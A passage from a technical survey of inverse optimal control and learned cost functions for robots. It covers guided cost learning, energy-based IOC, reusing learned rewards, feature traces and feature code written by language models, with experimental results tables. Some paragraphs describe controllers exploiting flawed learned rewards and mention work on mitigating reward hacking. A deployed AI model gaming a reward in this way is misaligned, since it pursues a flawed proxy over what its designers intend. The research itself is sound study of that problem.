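The learner has the features φ but not the features ρ. The missing features are waves such as 1 + cos(2πaz), where z is one state or control variable and a is a whole number. The length of d sets the size of the unknown term.

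They compared a residual method with three methods that plan a new movement for each guess at the weights. The three test systems were a linear system, a vehicle that steers at constant speed, and a flexible rod held at both ends. With no unknown term and perfect recordings, the residual method was faster and more accurate than the nested search, which was the most accurate of the other three:

| System | Nested search: time | Nested search: squared trajectory error | Residual method: time | Residual method: squared trajectory error |
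|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 280 s | 0.000014 | 4 s | Practically zero |
| Steered vehicle | 448 s | 0.000016 | 2 s | 0.0000000008 |
| Flexible rod | 95 s | 0.000019 | 1 s | 0.000006 |

Then they added unknown terms of increasing size. Small terms hardly affected the three planning methods, whose numerical errors were larger, but bigger ones made their predictions worse. The residual method kept improving as the unknown term shrank, except on the rod, where the planner's tolerance limited every method. With large unknown terms, all four methods performed about equally well.

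These results are much more favourable to the residual method than those of Karg and colleagues. One likely reason is that the learner still had all the main features, and the unknown term only added ripples to the cost. Karg and colleagues removed the feature that specified where the mass should go, so the remaining terms could only slow it down.

Johnson and colleagues report that all the methods could approximate the recorded movements despite the unknown term, so a designer who looked only at the trajectory error would have little reason to suspect that a small term was missing. Because the tests used one set of start and end conditions per system, the results don't show whether the learned costs would also work from other starting points.

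### How flexible features hide the error

All these tests check whether the recorded behaviour conflicts with every available choice of weights. They can detect a missing feature if it has a large effect that the known features can't reproduce. Adding more features makes that effect easier to reproduce, so the tests may no longer detect the problem, even if none of the new features is the right one.

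Two free parameters give two optimality equations, so with three features some non-zero weights always satisfy them, whatever the person's reasons were. Requiring non-negative weights rules out some of these solutions, but with dozens of features one often remains. The residual is then zero, and the recording can also appear optimal under the distance test.

Bobu and colleagues regard this as a fundamental problem for their method too. If the family of cost functions is flexible, the robot may find weights that explain each input well enough for it to treat the remaining mismatch as noise. They expect detecting the error to require many varied inputs, because a wrong explanation is less likely to fit them all.

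Suppose a robot has a grid of local functions over the table but no feature for the person demonstrating the task. If she always guides the cup around her chair, the robot can fit her demonstrations by raising the cost of the grid points near the chair, and more demonstrations like these will only make it more confident. If she then moves to the other side of the table, she will guide the cup through the area that the robot has learned to avoid. No single set of weights on the grid can explain both groups of demonstrations well, so the robot's confidence should fall.

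## Learning the cost from the raw state with neural networks

A grid over the table can't represent the person because its only input is a position on the table. A neural network can take the *raw state* as input, meaning unprocessed data such as joint angles, object positions or camera pixels. The network learns from the demonstrations which properties of the state affect the cost, so the designer doesn't write formulas for features.

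### Why designers turn to networks

The best argument for networks is that nobody can list in advance everything that matters. Zhang, Sikchi and colleagues (2025), in *CREStE*, study robots that travel through cities without a detailed map. Such a robot should prefer concrete to grass, use crosswalks and avoid sharp drops at the kerb. A designer can list these preferences, but the next street may contain something the list omits. Features designed from the list may not register it, whereas a network that receives the camera image at least has the information.

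Designers can also know what matters but fail to write a good formula for it. Finn and colleagues tried to design a cost by hand for a robot that slides a plate into a dish rack, but the robot moved too aggressively and cracked a plate.

Some earlier methods partly automated the design of features and costs. Boosting, which Ratliff and others applied to planning costs from 2007, builds a cost by adding simple functions one at a time, each chosen to correct the mistakes of the current cost. Tree-based methods apply a series of yes-or-no tests to given measurements and turn the results into new features. But Finn and colleagues point out that boosting and Gaussian processes generally still started from features a designer had picked.

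### Guided cost learning

Finn and colleagues' method, guided cost learning, keeps the maximum entropy model but replaces the weighted sum w·Φ(τ) with the output of a network, c_θ(τ), where θ stands for all the network's parameters. Fitting the model means minimising

L(θ) = average of c_θ over the demonstrations + log Z(θ)

The robot can't add up exp(−c_θ(τ)) over every possible trajectory, so it estimates Z from M trajectories that it has actually carried out:

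Z ≈ (1/M) Σ_j exp(−c_θ(τ_j)) / q(τ_j)

Here q(τ_j) is the probability density of trajectory τ_j under the robot's controller. Dividing by it keeps the trajectories that the controller produces most often from counting too much.

In the two-path example with both weights at 1, Z is e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁵, or 0.0251. Suppose the controller takes the direct path 90% of the time. Each sample of the direct path contributes e⁻⁵/0.9 = 0.0075, and each sample of the detour contributes e⁻⁴/0.1 = 0.183. The average approaches Z over many samples, but a batch without any detours would give an estimate less than a third of the true value. If the controller takes the detour 73% of the time, as the model predicts, either path contributes 0.0251, so a single sample is enough to estimate Z.

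The best controller for estimating Z is therefore one that already follows the learned cost. Since the cost isn't known at the start, the method improves the two together:

1. Start with a controller that moves randomly or roughly follows the average demonstration.
2. Run the controller a few times (five in the simulations) and add the new trajectories to all the earlier ones.
3. Adjust the network to lower the cost of the demonstrations and raise the cost of the robot's own trajectories. Each of these counts in proportion to exp(−c_θ)/q, so trajectories that the network rates as cheap have the most influence.
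4. Improve the controller a little under the new cost. This uses a linear approximation of the dynamics, fitted to the latest trajectories, and a limit on how far the controller can change.
5. Repeat, and return both the cost and the controller.

Many older methods solved a complete planning problem for every candidate cost function. Guided cost learning takes only one small step towards a solution for each candidate, and it needs no model of the arm or the objects.

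In step 3, each small batch of the robot's trajectories has to include some demonstrations. Otherwise the network can keep reducing L(θ) without limit by assigning higher costs to the robot's trajectories. In step 4, the controller has to be rewarded for variety as well as low cost, so that its trajectories spread out as the maximum entropy model predicts. Finn and colleagues checked this with a simulated point mass whose true distribution of movements they knew. When they removed the reward for variety, the method found the right average path but no variation around it. It found too much variation when they left out the division by q, as some earlier work had recommended.

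### The form of the cost

The network doesn't output the cost directly. It turns the state x into a list of learned features, y = f_θ(x), and the cost at each time step is

c_θ(x, u) = ‖Ay + b‖² + w_u‖u‖²

The algorithm learns the matrix A and the vector b along with the network. The second term is the squared torque multiplied by a weight w_u that the designer fixes. The networks had one or two hidden layers and produced 20 learned features for a simple navigation task and 100 for the other tasks. In the simulations, the whole cost had between 3,000 and 16,000 parameters.

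For comparison, Finn and colleagues also tried an *affine* cost, which skips the network and sets y = x. This limits the cost to a bowl shape. Suppose a robot has to pour from a cup, and the inputs are the cup's distance from the target and its tilt. The starting position, far away and upright, has a cost of 4, and the final position, at the target and tilted, has a cost of 0. Halfway between them, Ay + b is half its starting value, so the cost is 1. A half-tilted cup halfway to the target therefore has a much lower cost than the starting position, although it would already be spilling. A network can assign that state a high cost while keeping the cost low at both ends.

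### Two assumptions about how costs change

Many different networks fit 20 or 30 demonstrations, so Finn and colleagues added two penalties, or *regularisers*, which favour some of these networks over others. The first applies to the demonstrations and the robot's own trajectories:

Σ_t [(c(x_{t+1}) − c(x_t)) − (c(x_t) − c(x_{t−1}))]²

The regulariser is zero if the cost changes by the same amount at every step. Suppose a plate touches the rack and the cost goes 1, 1, 10, 10. The penalty is 9² + 9² = 162, while a steady rise of 1, 4, 7, 10 has no penalty. The regulariser builds in the assumption that preferences have no sharp boundaries, and it pushes the network to spread the cost of a collision over the moments before it. Finn and colleagues acknowledge that sharp changes are sometimes right, but found gradual ones good enough for their tasks.

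The second regulariser applies only to the demonstrations:

Σ_t [max(0, c(x_t) − c(x_{t−1}) − 1)]²

The penalty is meant to make the cost fall steadily during a demonstration, although its formula only penalises rises of more than 1 per step. It assumes that the task is to reach some target condition and that the person gets closer to it all the time.

Carrying coffee doesn't fit this assumption well. Suppose the person has to take the cup through a narrow gap beside the laptop, and her true cost at five successive points is 5, 4, 7, 3 and 1. The rise from 4 to 7 adds a penalty of 4. A network can avoid the penalty by learning a lower cost for the gap than her true one, and a robot using the learned cost might then go through the gap even when a wider route is available.

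In simulated tests on reaching and on inserting a peg into a hole, the first regulariser improved the results in all four settings and the second in three. Without the first, the peg never went in.

### Plates and almonds

In simulation, guided cost learning could generally learn harder tasks than two older sampling methods, relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning and the path integral method that Mainprice and colleagues used. More samples rarely helped the older methods, because all the samples came from the same fixed distribution.

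Finn and colleagues then taught a PR2 robot two tasks by guiding its arm: placing a plate gently in a particular slot of a dish rack, and pouring almonds from one cup into another. They compared three ways of producing the movements. The first used relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning. The second used the controller that guided cost learning produces along with the cost. The third, reoptimisation, kept the learned cost fixed and trained a new controller on it for a new target position.

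| Task and type of cost | Relative entropy method | Controller learned with the cost | New controller, fixed cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate, network | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Almonds, network | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
| Almonds, affine | 0% | 0% | Not tested |

The almond percentages are the share of 15 almonds that ended up in the target cup, averaged over two cup positions. The controller learned with the cost therefore transferred about 13 almonds, and the new controller about five.

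The difference between 84.7% and 34% shows that a controller can imitate well even when the learned cost is unreliable on its own. The better controller was trained on the new cup position while the cost was still changing. Whenever it found a bad movement to which the network gave a low cost, the next update raised the cost of that movement. Once the cost is fixed, nothing corrects such errors. Finn and colleagues conclude that on hard tasks the cost explains the demonstrations only locally, and suggest that a robot can keep the controller and discard the cost. This is sensible if the robot only has to get almonds into a cup, but it gives up the main reason for learning a cost, which was to plan in situations the demonstrator never visited.

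The plate task was an easier test of reoptimisation than the almond task. The demonstrations covered nine positions along a 43 cm rack, and the tenth position, used during learning, lay between them. More importantly, the cost's inputs were the gripper's position and velocity relative to the target slot. The same final approach gives the same inputs wherever the slot is, so the network didn't have to generalise much. In the almond task, the network had to infer the cup's position from camera data. This difference may explain much of the gap between reoptimisation's 100% success rate on the plate task and its 34% on the almond task, although pouring is also harder than placing a plate.

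### What the designer still chose

Finn and colleagues describe the method as needing no hand-designed features, but they still made several choices that limit or shape the cost:

| Choice | Acts as a feature? | Effect on the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper measured relative to the target slot | Yes | The cost can't depend on where the slot is in the room |
| Joint angles left out of the cost's inputs | Yes, by omission | Two postures with the same gripper motion differ only through torque |
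| Points tracked in the camera image | Yes, though an algorithm found them | The cost can't depend on anything the points don't follow |
| Squared torque with a fixed weight | Yes, and its weight is fixed too | The demonstrations can't change the penalty on effort |
| The two regularisers | No | They favour gradual, falling costs but don't rule out others |

The identical-features argument applies to the first four rows, so a larger network would have the same limits. For instance, the plate network can't learn to keep the arm's elbow away from someone's face.

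The tracked points came from an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress an image and then reconstruct it. Finn and colleagues trained it on 3,000 images from the 30 pouring demonstrations, then kept only two of its points. Because the autoencoder is trained to reconstruct images, its points may not track what the demonstrator cares about. For example, a laptop that never moved during the demonstrations might well get no point.

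They also tried to learn the cost directly from pixels, without this step, and failed. They attribute this to the problem being too underdetermined, since an image offers far more ways to tell the demonstrations from the robot's own attempts. For example, if the person's hands are visible in every demonstration, a network could learn to assign a low cost to images that show hands.

Like features, the regularisers build in some of the designer's assumptions about what is good, but they don't discard any information, so they aren't features in the sense used so far. A designer who picks distance to the goal as a feature assumes that getting closer is good. Requiring the cost to fall during demonstrations builds in a very similar assumption.

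### Energy-based inverse optimal control

*Energy-Based Continuous Inverse Optimal Control* fits a network without training a controller. It assumes that the dynamics are known and alternates between two steps. The first draws sample movements from the current model by repeatedly adjusting a sequence of controls, u:

u_new = u − (δ²/2) ∂C/∂u + δz

Each adjustment changes the controls slightly in the direction that lowers the cost, then adds random noise, z. The parameter δ sets the step size. After 64 adjustments, the resulting movement serves as an approximate sample from the maximum entropy model. The second step changes the network's parameters to raise the cost of these samples and lower the cost of the demonstrations. When the cost is a weighted sum of features, this update is the same as in feature matching.

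The method learned from 44,000 four-second recordings of highway driving in Massachusetts. The table compares three cost functions by their average error, in metres, in predicting the car's position. The second passes the features at each moment through a small network. The third uses a convolutional network that takes in the features over the whole movement, so its output can depend on their order.

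| Cost | After 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.255 | 0.401 | 0.637 |
| Network, moment by moment | 0.237 | 0.379 | 0.607 |
| Network, whole movement | 0.234 | 0.372 | 0.572 |

The networks reduced the three-second error by 5% and 10%. However, all three costs used the same ten hand-designed features, such as distance from the lane centre, difference from the speed limit and distance to the nearest obstacle. The comparison therefore measures the benefit of combining features more flexibly, and does not show whether a network can do without hand-designed features.

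The fitting method made a bigger difference than the network. Levine and Koltun's Gaussian approximation gave a three-second error of 0.987 m, compared with 0.637 m for the weighted sum fitted by sampling. The test drives were randomly selected from the same stretch of highway, so these errors don't measure how well reoptimisation works in a new kind of scene.

### Reoptimising learned costs in new scenes

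Much of the later work reports how well a controller performs while the cost is still being learned. Ghanem, Howell and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, update a neural cost after every new piece of a demonstration, without storing the earlier ones. On four simulated tasks, they compared their method with a version of guided cost learning that used the same planner. A score of 1 matches the demonstrator:

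| Task | Guided cost learning | Recursive method |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Driving a car up a hill | 0.25 | 0.68 |
| Two-legged running | −0.23 | 0.50 |
| One-legged hopping | 0.69 | 0.80 |

These are averages over all of learning, so a method that learns faster scores higher than a slower one, even if both end up equally good. The tests also took place in the same environment as the demonstrations. The results are good evidence of faster imitation, but they give little evidence about whether the costs would work in other environments.

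McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, tested whether a learned reward can be reused. They learned a reward, froze it, and trained a new controller on it from scratch in the same environment. They call the result a *relearning failure* when the new controller does badly even though the original one did well.

Their main test used the simulated two-legged runner. The more training the original controller had between rounds of data collection, the better it ran, but the worse the new controllers did. McKinney and colleagues suggest that a skilled controller produces almost nothing but good movements, so the network is trained on few bad or mediocre ones. A new controller starts out moving badly, and these are the movements on which the network has had the least training. The true reward was roughly linear in the network's inputs, so the network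 could easily have represented it.

In a second test, the agent had to stay in one of two rooms. Networks sometimes assigned very high rewards to places that the training data hardly covered, and new controllers steered the agent there. Averaging the rewards of five networks removed the problem, because they rarely made the same mistake.

These rewards came from comparisons between pairs of movements, not from demonstrations, so the results may not carry over exactly. Guided cost learning has some protection because it keeps the clumsy trajectories from its early rounds. But there may be few of these trajectories if the first controller already follows the average demonstration.

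Reusing a learned reward to train new controllers sometimes works. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) starts with a flawed reward function and corrects it using feedback. New controllers trained on the corrected rewards were nearly optimal in simulations of traffic, blood glucose and a pandemic. In the glucose simulation, though, performance got worse when training ran much longer than it had during the repair.

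#### Opening a different box

*Beyond Pixels* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest recent test on a real arm. They learned rewards for opening a hinged box, then reused them unchanged to train new controllers after moving the box or the camera, or replacing the box. One reward was a neural network called ReWiND, trained on a large collection of robot videos plus five demonstrations of the task. The other was a short program written by a language model, with numerical settings tuned to five demonstrations. The program takes as input the positions of tracked points on the gripper and the box, measured relative to the object, instead of the image.

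Each controller had 30 minutes of training and then 20 attempts:

| Change | Network reward | Program reward |
|---|---|---|
| Box moved 5 cm in each direction | 10 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Box moved 10 cm in each direction | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Camera turned by nearly 45 degrees | 2 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| First new box | 0 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Second new box | 0 of 20 | 17 of 20 |

In the original scene, the network reward produced 8 successes in 20 after 20 minutes and 20 in 20 after 40 minutes. The 30-minute limit may therefore somewhat understate its performance, but a network that generalised well should still have produced some successes.

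The test is also easier for the program than it looks. Xu and colleagues add the difference in the program's output between successive steps to the reward, so the added terms telescope as described earlier and can't change which behaviour is best. Because a separate success signal defines the task, the learned part only has to guide the robot towards the goal, whereas a cost from IOC also has to define the goal.

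Xu and colleagues also replaced the program with a transformer, a type of neural network, and gave it the same tracked points. During successful movements, the transformer's reward rose even more steadily than the program's, with a correlation with time of 0.99 against 0.97. But the transformer was worse at ranking successes, partial successes and random movements, with a correlation of 0.60 against 0.80. This gap was smaller when the objects moved, with correlations of 0.52 and 0.57.

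This suggests that relative positions account for much of the ability to handle new locations, while the program's structure mainly helps to recognise failures. The five demonstrations include no failures, so the network could simply learn that later moments are better.

#### Driving and navigation

Learned driving costs have worked on real roads, usually with other parts of the planner limiting the effect of their errors. *TreeIRL* (2025) describes an earlier system, DriveIRL, in which a generator proposes a set of trajectories and a learned reward selects one. DriveIRL drove a real car comfortably in Las Vegas. A learned reward is much less likely to lead to a bad choice when it only selects from sensible candidates than when an optimiser searches all possible trajectories and may find one that the network wrongly rates as excellent.

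Other driving systems reintroduce named features. The network in *IRL-VLA* (2025) predicts separate scores for things like collisions, traffic rules and comfort, and the final reward is their weighted sum. *DriveReward* (2026) uses a network's predicted scores to supplement rule-based rewards, which made several driving models safer but slightly less efficient.

CREStE is good evidence that a learned cost can generalize to new places when a robot navigates foot-accessible streets. Its network converts camera and depth images into a map that assigns a reward to each location around the robot. A planner combines this map with a hand-written term for distance to the goal. Zhang and colleagues tested CREStE in six urban environments, including some that were not in its training data. It needed 70% fewer human interventions than the best existing methods, and only one on a 2 km route through an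 unseen area.

CREStE had two advantages over guided cost learning. Its visual features came from large networks trained on images from the internet, so it didn't have to learn what a kerb looks like from a few demonstrations. People also gave it counterfactuals, which are paths the robot should not take. If every demonstration stays on a grey pavement next to a green lawn, the colour, the texture or the kerb could explain the choice of path. A counterfactual path along a grey road rules out colour as the explanation.

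However, a controller can fail in a new scene even when its reward still works there. *RoboScape-R* (2025) compares four types of reward on robot manipulation. In an unfamiliar environment, a hand-written rule and a reward from a large video-prediction model both tracked a successful movement correctly, while a smaller reward network that had never seen the scene gave meaningless values. Yet in the examples shown, the controller trained with the hand-written rule failed the task there, and only the one trained with the video-prediction model completed it.

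### Can varied data replace features?

Defenders of networks can reply that all these failures come from narrow data. A feature such as distance to the laptop encodes the fact that the laptop matters wherever it is. Demonstrations with the laptop in 50 different places contain the same information, and the designer doesn't have to know about laptops.

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues provide the best evidence for this in *Robometer* (2026). They trained a reward model on over a million trajectories from 21 types of robot, including many failed attempts. The model takes a video and an instruction and estimates how much of the task is complete. With its rewards, an existing robot controller's success rate on a real task rose from 20% to 85% in under 45 minutes, compared with 55% for the strongest rival reward model. On a two-stage task, the success rate rose from 20% to 70%, while the rival brought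 no improvement. The rival often gave the maximum reward for picking up the wrong object.

They also tested which components matter, using 976 new trajectories from scenes outside the training data. The first score in the table measures how steadily the reward rises during successful attempts. The second measures how well the final reward ranks failed, mediocre and successful attempts, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance.

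| Training | Steady rise | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts, with progress labels | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| The same, plus comparisons between videos | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| The same, plus failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| Everything, but with a smaller network in place of the pretrained model | 0.51 | 0.01 |

The first score hardly changes across the top three rows, while the second doubles. As the transformer on the box task also showed, a reward can follow successful movements almost perfectly and still be poor at detecting bad ones. Failed attempts correct much of this weakness, but ordinary demonstrations don't include any.

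The last row is evidence against the simplest form of the reply. A network of 500 million parameters, trained on a million varied trajectories, ranked attempts no better than chance. The full model was larger, with about four billion parameters, and had been pretrained on huge amounts of text and images, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of pretraining.

Robometer also measures something narrower than a person's preferences. For successful attempts, the progress label is the share of time that has passed, so a frame halfway through the video counts as half complete. This is close to the assumption behind Finn and colleagues' second regulariser. The model reduces each video to eight evenly spaced frames to keep the video's length from affecting its evaluation. The same movement at twice the speed gives practically the same eight frames, so the model can't represent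 a preference for carrying coffee slowly, whatever data it receives.

Earlier theoretical results show that a reward can transfer to new environments if the demonstrations come from sufficiently different dynamics. The heavier load in the earlier example helped for the same reason. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) builds on these results with an algorithm that first cycles through all the available dynamics, then collects demonstrations under whichever would reduce uncertainty most. This considerably reduced the number of demonstrations needed in the paper's experiments.

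*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues instead for taking the new environment into account while still learning from the old one. Guided cost learning did something similar when it kept updating the cost at the new cup position. The drawback is that the robot has to go on learning in every new scene.

To collect varied data, the designer also has to decide what to vary. With five factors, such as the laptop's position, the person's position and how full the cup is, and three settings for each, there are 243 combinations to demonstrate. An algorithm that picks the most informative combinations can reduce this number, but it picks only from the conditions the designer has included. If the person sits next to the laptop in all of them, a network trained on the results can still confuse the two.

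## Learning features separately from the weights

A demonstration has to teach a robot both which features matter and how much weight to give them. A person can instead teach these separately. For example, she can first teach the robot the feature "closeness to a laptop", then use a demonstration or a push only to set its weight.

### Feature traces

*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* introduces the *feature trace* as a kind of input for the first step. To teach closeness to the laptop, the person puts the robot's hand directly above the laptop, where the feature is highest, and moves it outwards until she is comfortable with the distance. She repeats this in several directions and from different heights. She doesn't have to put a number on the feature, which people do unreliably. If a feature doesn't run from its highest to its lowest value along a single path,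 she can add rough percentages for the start and the end.

The person ends a trace at a distance that suits her, which sets the radius that the designer of a hinge would otherwise have to guess. Traces also cover places that people avoid in sensible demonstrations, such as the space right above the laptop, where the Gaussian process in the earlier example learned too low a cost.

Each state in a trace should have a higher feature value than every later state, so a trace of n states gives n(n − 1)/2 ordered pairs. The traces in the experiments averaged 31 states, and a trace of that length gives 465 pairs.

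A neural network φ takes one state and outputs one number. For a pair in which s comes before s′, the network's probability for the correct order is

P(s, s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

Training minimises the sum of −log P over the pairs. If the network outputs 1.0 for the earlier state and 0.8 for the later one, the probability is 55% and the loss is 0.60. With outputs of 2 and 0, the probability rises to 88% and the loss falls to 0.13.

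With ordered pairs alone, the learned feature could start at 5 on one trace and at 2 on another, even though the person began both above the laptop. The method therefore also pairs the starting states of different traces, and does the same for the end states. For these pairs the loss is −log P(s, s′) − log P(s′, s), which is lowest when the two values are equal. Ten traces give only 90 such pairs, against thousands of ordered ones, so training repeats them and gives them ten times the weight.

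The comparisons do not determine the feature's shape. The hinge 0.3 − d and its square both fall along every trace, so both order every pair correctly. But in the earlier clearance example, a large enough weight on the hinge keeps the cup 30 cm away, while any weight on its square lets the cup come closer. The training procedure determines the shape, and the person has little influence over it.

### Adding the feature to the cost

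When the robot has low confidence in its known features during a task, the arm stops and the person gives traces to teach it a new one. The robot adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero, then goes back to the push it could not explain.

Suppose the push in the earlier example of the tilted cup reduced the total tilt by 3 and the table-distance feature by 0.4. With a step size of 0.5, the weight on tilt rises from 0 to 1.5. The weight on table distance stays the same, because the method updates only the weight of the feature that changed most.

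A person can also build a whole cost function this way, by teaching the robot each feature in turn and then giving a few demonstrations. The robot learns the weights from these demonstrations by feature matching.

### Tests with an expert

The first experiment tested the features alone. An expert taught a real seven-jointed arm six features: distance from the table, keeping a cup upright, closeness to a laptop, closeness to a laptop in a new position, personal space, and closeness to two objects or the gap between them. The expert recorded 20 traces for most features and 40 each for the new laptop position and the two objects. The network's input was the hand's orientation for the upright cup and, for the other features, 27 numbers giving the positions of the arm's joints and the objects.

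To measure the error, the experimenters compared the learned and true features at 10,000 states across the arm's reach, many of them far from any trace. Four traces were enough to learn the table and laptop features. With ten, most of the learned features closely resembled the true ones. The feature for two objects had only roughly the right shape, and its details appeared only when the network received the nine position coordinates of the hand and the two objects.

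Training on positions and orientation together, 36 numbers in all, worked much worse for personal space and the new laptop position. The inputs overlap, and the network picked up accidental correlations between them. As a partial fix, the experimenters trained one network on positions and another on orientation, using half of the traces, and kept whichever did better on the other half. This picked the right inputs about 85% of the time, but a wrong choice made the feature worse. Choosing one network also rules out any feature that needs both kinds of input, such as a tilt that matters only above the laptop.

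The next experiment tested whether a learned feature improves the cost. The robot knew two features and lacked a third, which was laptop closeness, table distance or personal space. For comparison, the experimenters used a method similar to guided cost learning to train a neural cost on demonstrations. This network received the two known features and the 27 numbers, and its demonstrations had about twice as many states as the traces.

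The cost with the taught feature was closer to the true cost than the neural cost was at every amount of data, up to ten traces or ten demonstrations. Unlike the neural cost, it also kept improving with more data. It again did better when the experimenters planned new movements between 100 random pairs of starting points and goals. This is good evidence that ten traces can be more useful than ten demonstrations, although the expert knew how the algorithm worked and chose traces to suit it.

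### Tests with novices

Twelve people with technical backgrounds then taught three features in an online simulator by dragging the arm with a mouse, giving ten traces for each feature. Their features had much smaller errors than an untrained network and were not significantly worse than an expert's (p = 0.096).

The experimenters also used the novices' features to learn costs. An expert supplied the corrections or demonstrations that set the weights.

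| What people taught | Teacher | Compared with the neural cost |
|---|---|---|
| One missing feature | Expert | Closer to the true cost |
| One missing feature | Novices | Closer to the true cost |
| Every feature | Expert | Closer overall, but planned movements were better only with two or three features |
| Every feature | Novices | No significant difference |

When the whole cost function depended on features taught by novices, learning the features separately had no reliable advantage. The comparison favored the neural cost function, which was learned from an expert's demonstrations on the real robot. Several participants also said they knew which traces they wanted to give but struggled to give them with a mouse. Still, people who set up robots at home will usually be novices, and nobody has shown that a novice can build a good cost function from scratch this way.

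The study also skipped the difficult step of identifying features, because the experimenters told participants which ones to teach and showed them what each looked like. In practice, the robot can detect that a feature is missing, but the person has to work out which one, and she may not know how to demonstrate something as abstract as comfort. When she builds the whole cost function, she has to identify every feature herself, as a designer would.

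The networks also can't learn from traces anything that depends on information missing from their inputs. They received positions or orientation at a single moment, so they could not learn a feature for how fast the coffee is carried, or one that distinguishes full cups from empty ones.

### Judging which movements are similar

In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) show a person three movements and ask which two are most similar, instead of asking her to name or demonstrate features. If she picks two that look quite different but both keep a cup low and away from a laptop, her answer is evidence that the cup's height and its distance from the laptop matter to her.

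A network converts each whole movement into a short list of numbers, six in the simulations. Call the two similar movements A and B and the third one C, and let D be the squared distance between two lists. The training loss is

max(0, D(A,B) − D(A,C) + m) + max(0, D(A,B) − D(B,C) + m)

Here m is a margin. If D(A,B) is 1, D(A,C) is 1.5, D(B,C) is 3 and m is 1, the first term is 0.5 and the second is zero. Training therefore moves A closer to B and farther from C.

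Unlike feature traces, this produces all the features at once, and the six numbers have no names, so a person can't check whether one of them is closeness to the laptop or adjust its weight by hand. The advantage is that people with opposite preferences can share the features. Someone with a full mug may want it far from the laptop, while someone with a small espresso may want it close by to keep the table clear. Bobu and colleagues learn each person's reward afterwards from choices between pairs of movements, though the features could also be used with demonstrations.

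In simulation, 2,037 numbers described each movement of a seven-jointed arm, and the true preferences depended on four features. With 100 answers to similarity questions, the method predicted preferences no better than an untrained network. With 1,000, it beat every alternative, including networks first trained on other people's preferences. Those networks often did worse than an untrained one, probably because they had learned features that only happened to correlate with the preferences in their training data.

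Ten people then each gave 100 similarity answers in a simpler task with only two features, the distances from the table and the laptop. The *SIRL* features predicted the true features about twice as well as an untrained network's features did. They also improved predictions of people's preferences (p = 0.025), even for people whose similarity answers were not used in training (p = 0.043). The improvement was much smaller than in simulation.

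Some participants found it hard to weigh the two features against each other. Suppose movement B is 10 cm closer to the laptop than movement A, and movement C tilts the cup 20 degrees more than A does. Whether B or C is more like A depends on how much each difference matters, so the answers contain some information about the weights, which the method was meant to leave for later.

The method also has no step for detecting a missing feature. The designer collects the answers in advance, and they can reveal only differences that appear in the movements shown. In the mirror-image example, someone thinking about the laptop may call the paths on its left and right similar. Training then gives the two paths nearly the same six numbers, which makes a later preference for the path away from her face very hard to learn, even though the original inputs included her position.

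### Features written by language models

The information in traces and similarity answers comes from the robot's user. A language model can instead supply general knowledge from its training text, such as the fact that coffee damages electronics. Several recent systems use a language model to write the features as code, and then use demonstrations to set the weights.

In *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) give a language model a demonstration and the movement the robot plans with its current cost. The model proposes one feature that could explain the difference and writes code to calculate it. The robot refits the weights, plans a new movement and compares it with the demonstration. If they still differ too much, the model proposes another feature.

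No person has to notice the missing feature, but the comparison needs a way to tell which differences matter. In simulation, Peng and colleagues measured the difference using the true features, which a real robot doesn't have. They suggest that a person would ideally judge which differences matter.

*ELEMENTAL* (Chen, Moorman and Gombolay, 2024) uses a model that also accepts images of the demonstration. It did better on eight of nine simulated tasks than EUREKA, in which a language model writes the whole reward, including the weights. About 80% of ELEMENTAL's first attempts at code ran without errors, compared with less than half of EUREKA's. These results support the idea that language models are better at choosing features than at weighting them, although EUREKA had no demonstrations, and each score is the best of three runs.

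After learning, ELEMENTAL compares the robot's feature totals with the demonstrator's and sends the differences back to the model, which revises the features. Without this step, the score for opening a cabinet fell from 0.36 to zero. But the totals cover only features the model has already written, so they can agree and prompt no revision even when an important feature is missing.

Designers can also reintroduce their knowledge through a language model's prompt. *CoRAL* (2026) generates costs without demonstrations, but its prompt lists the terms to include, such as distance to the goal, orientation and control effort. According to *DEMONSTRATE* (Rickenbach, Lee and colleagues, 2025), language models that formulate control problems often need example formulas from trained engineers. Its system uses inverse optimal control to replace those examples with demonstrations. In *GRACE* (Sapora,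 Hjelm and colleagues, 2025), language models use expert trajectories to write the entire reward function as code, which people can inspect, unlike a neural cost.

### Editing the feature list with typed corrections

Adding features one at a time can leave a robot with a long list of narrow or irrelevant ones. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents a system called FLEX that can also broaden and remove features. When someone types a correction such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model makes up to three kinds of edit:

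1. Add: if the current features don't cover the correction, the model names a new one, such as distance to the laptop, and writes code for it.
2. Generalise: the model infers the purpose of the correction and broadens features that serve it, for example from laptops to all electronics.
3. Mask: the model checks each feature separately and removes those that are irrelevant, such as distance to a bowl.

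Demonstrations then set the weights on whatever remains.

The first test used seven situations on a small grid, each needing a different combination of edits to the feature list. The comparison included Peng and colleagues' method, which only adds features; a method that starts with a long list and only removes them; and a single prompt that rewrites the whole list. Scores are on a scale from 0 for the worst possible path to 1 for the best.

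| Edits needed | FLEX | Adding only | Removing only | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Generalise | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Mask | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Add and generalise | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Add and mask | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| Mask and generalise | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| All three | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

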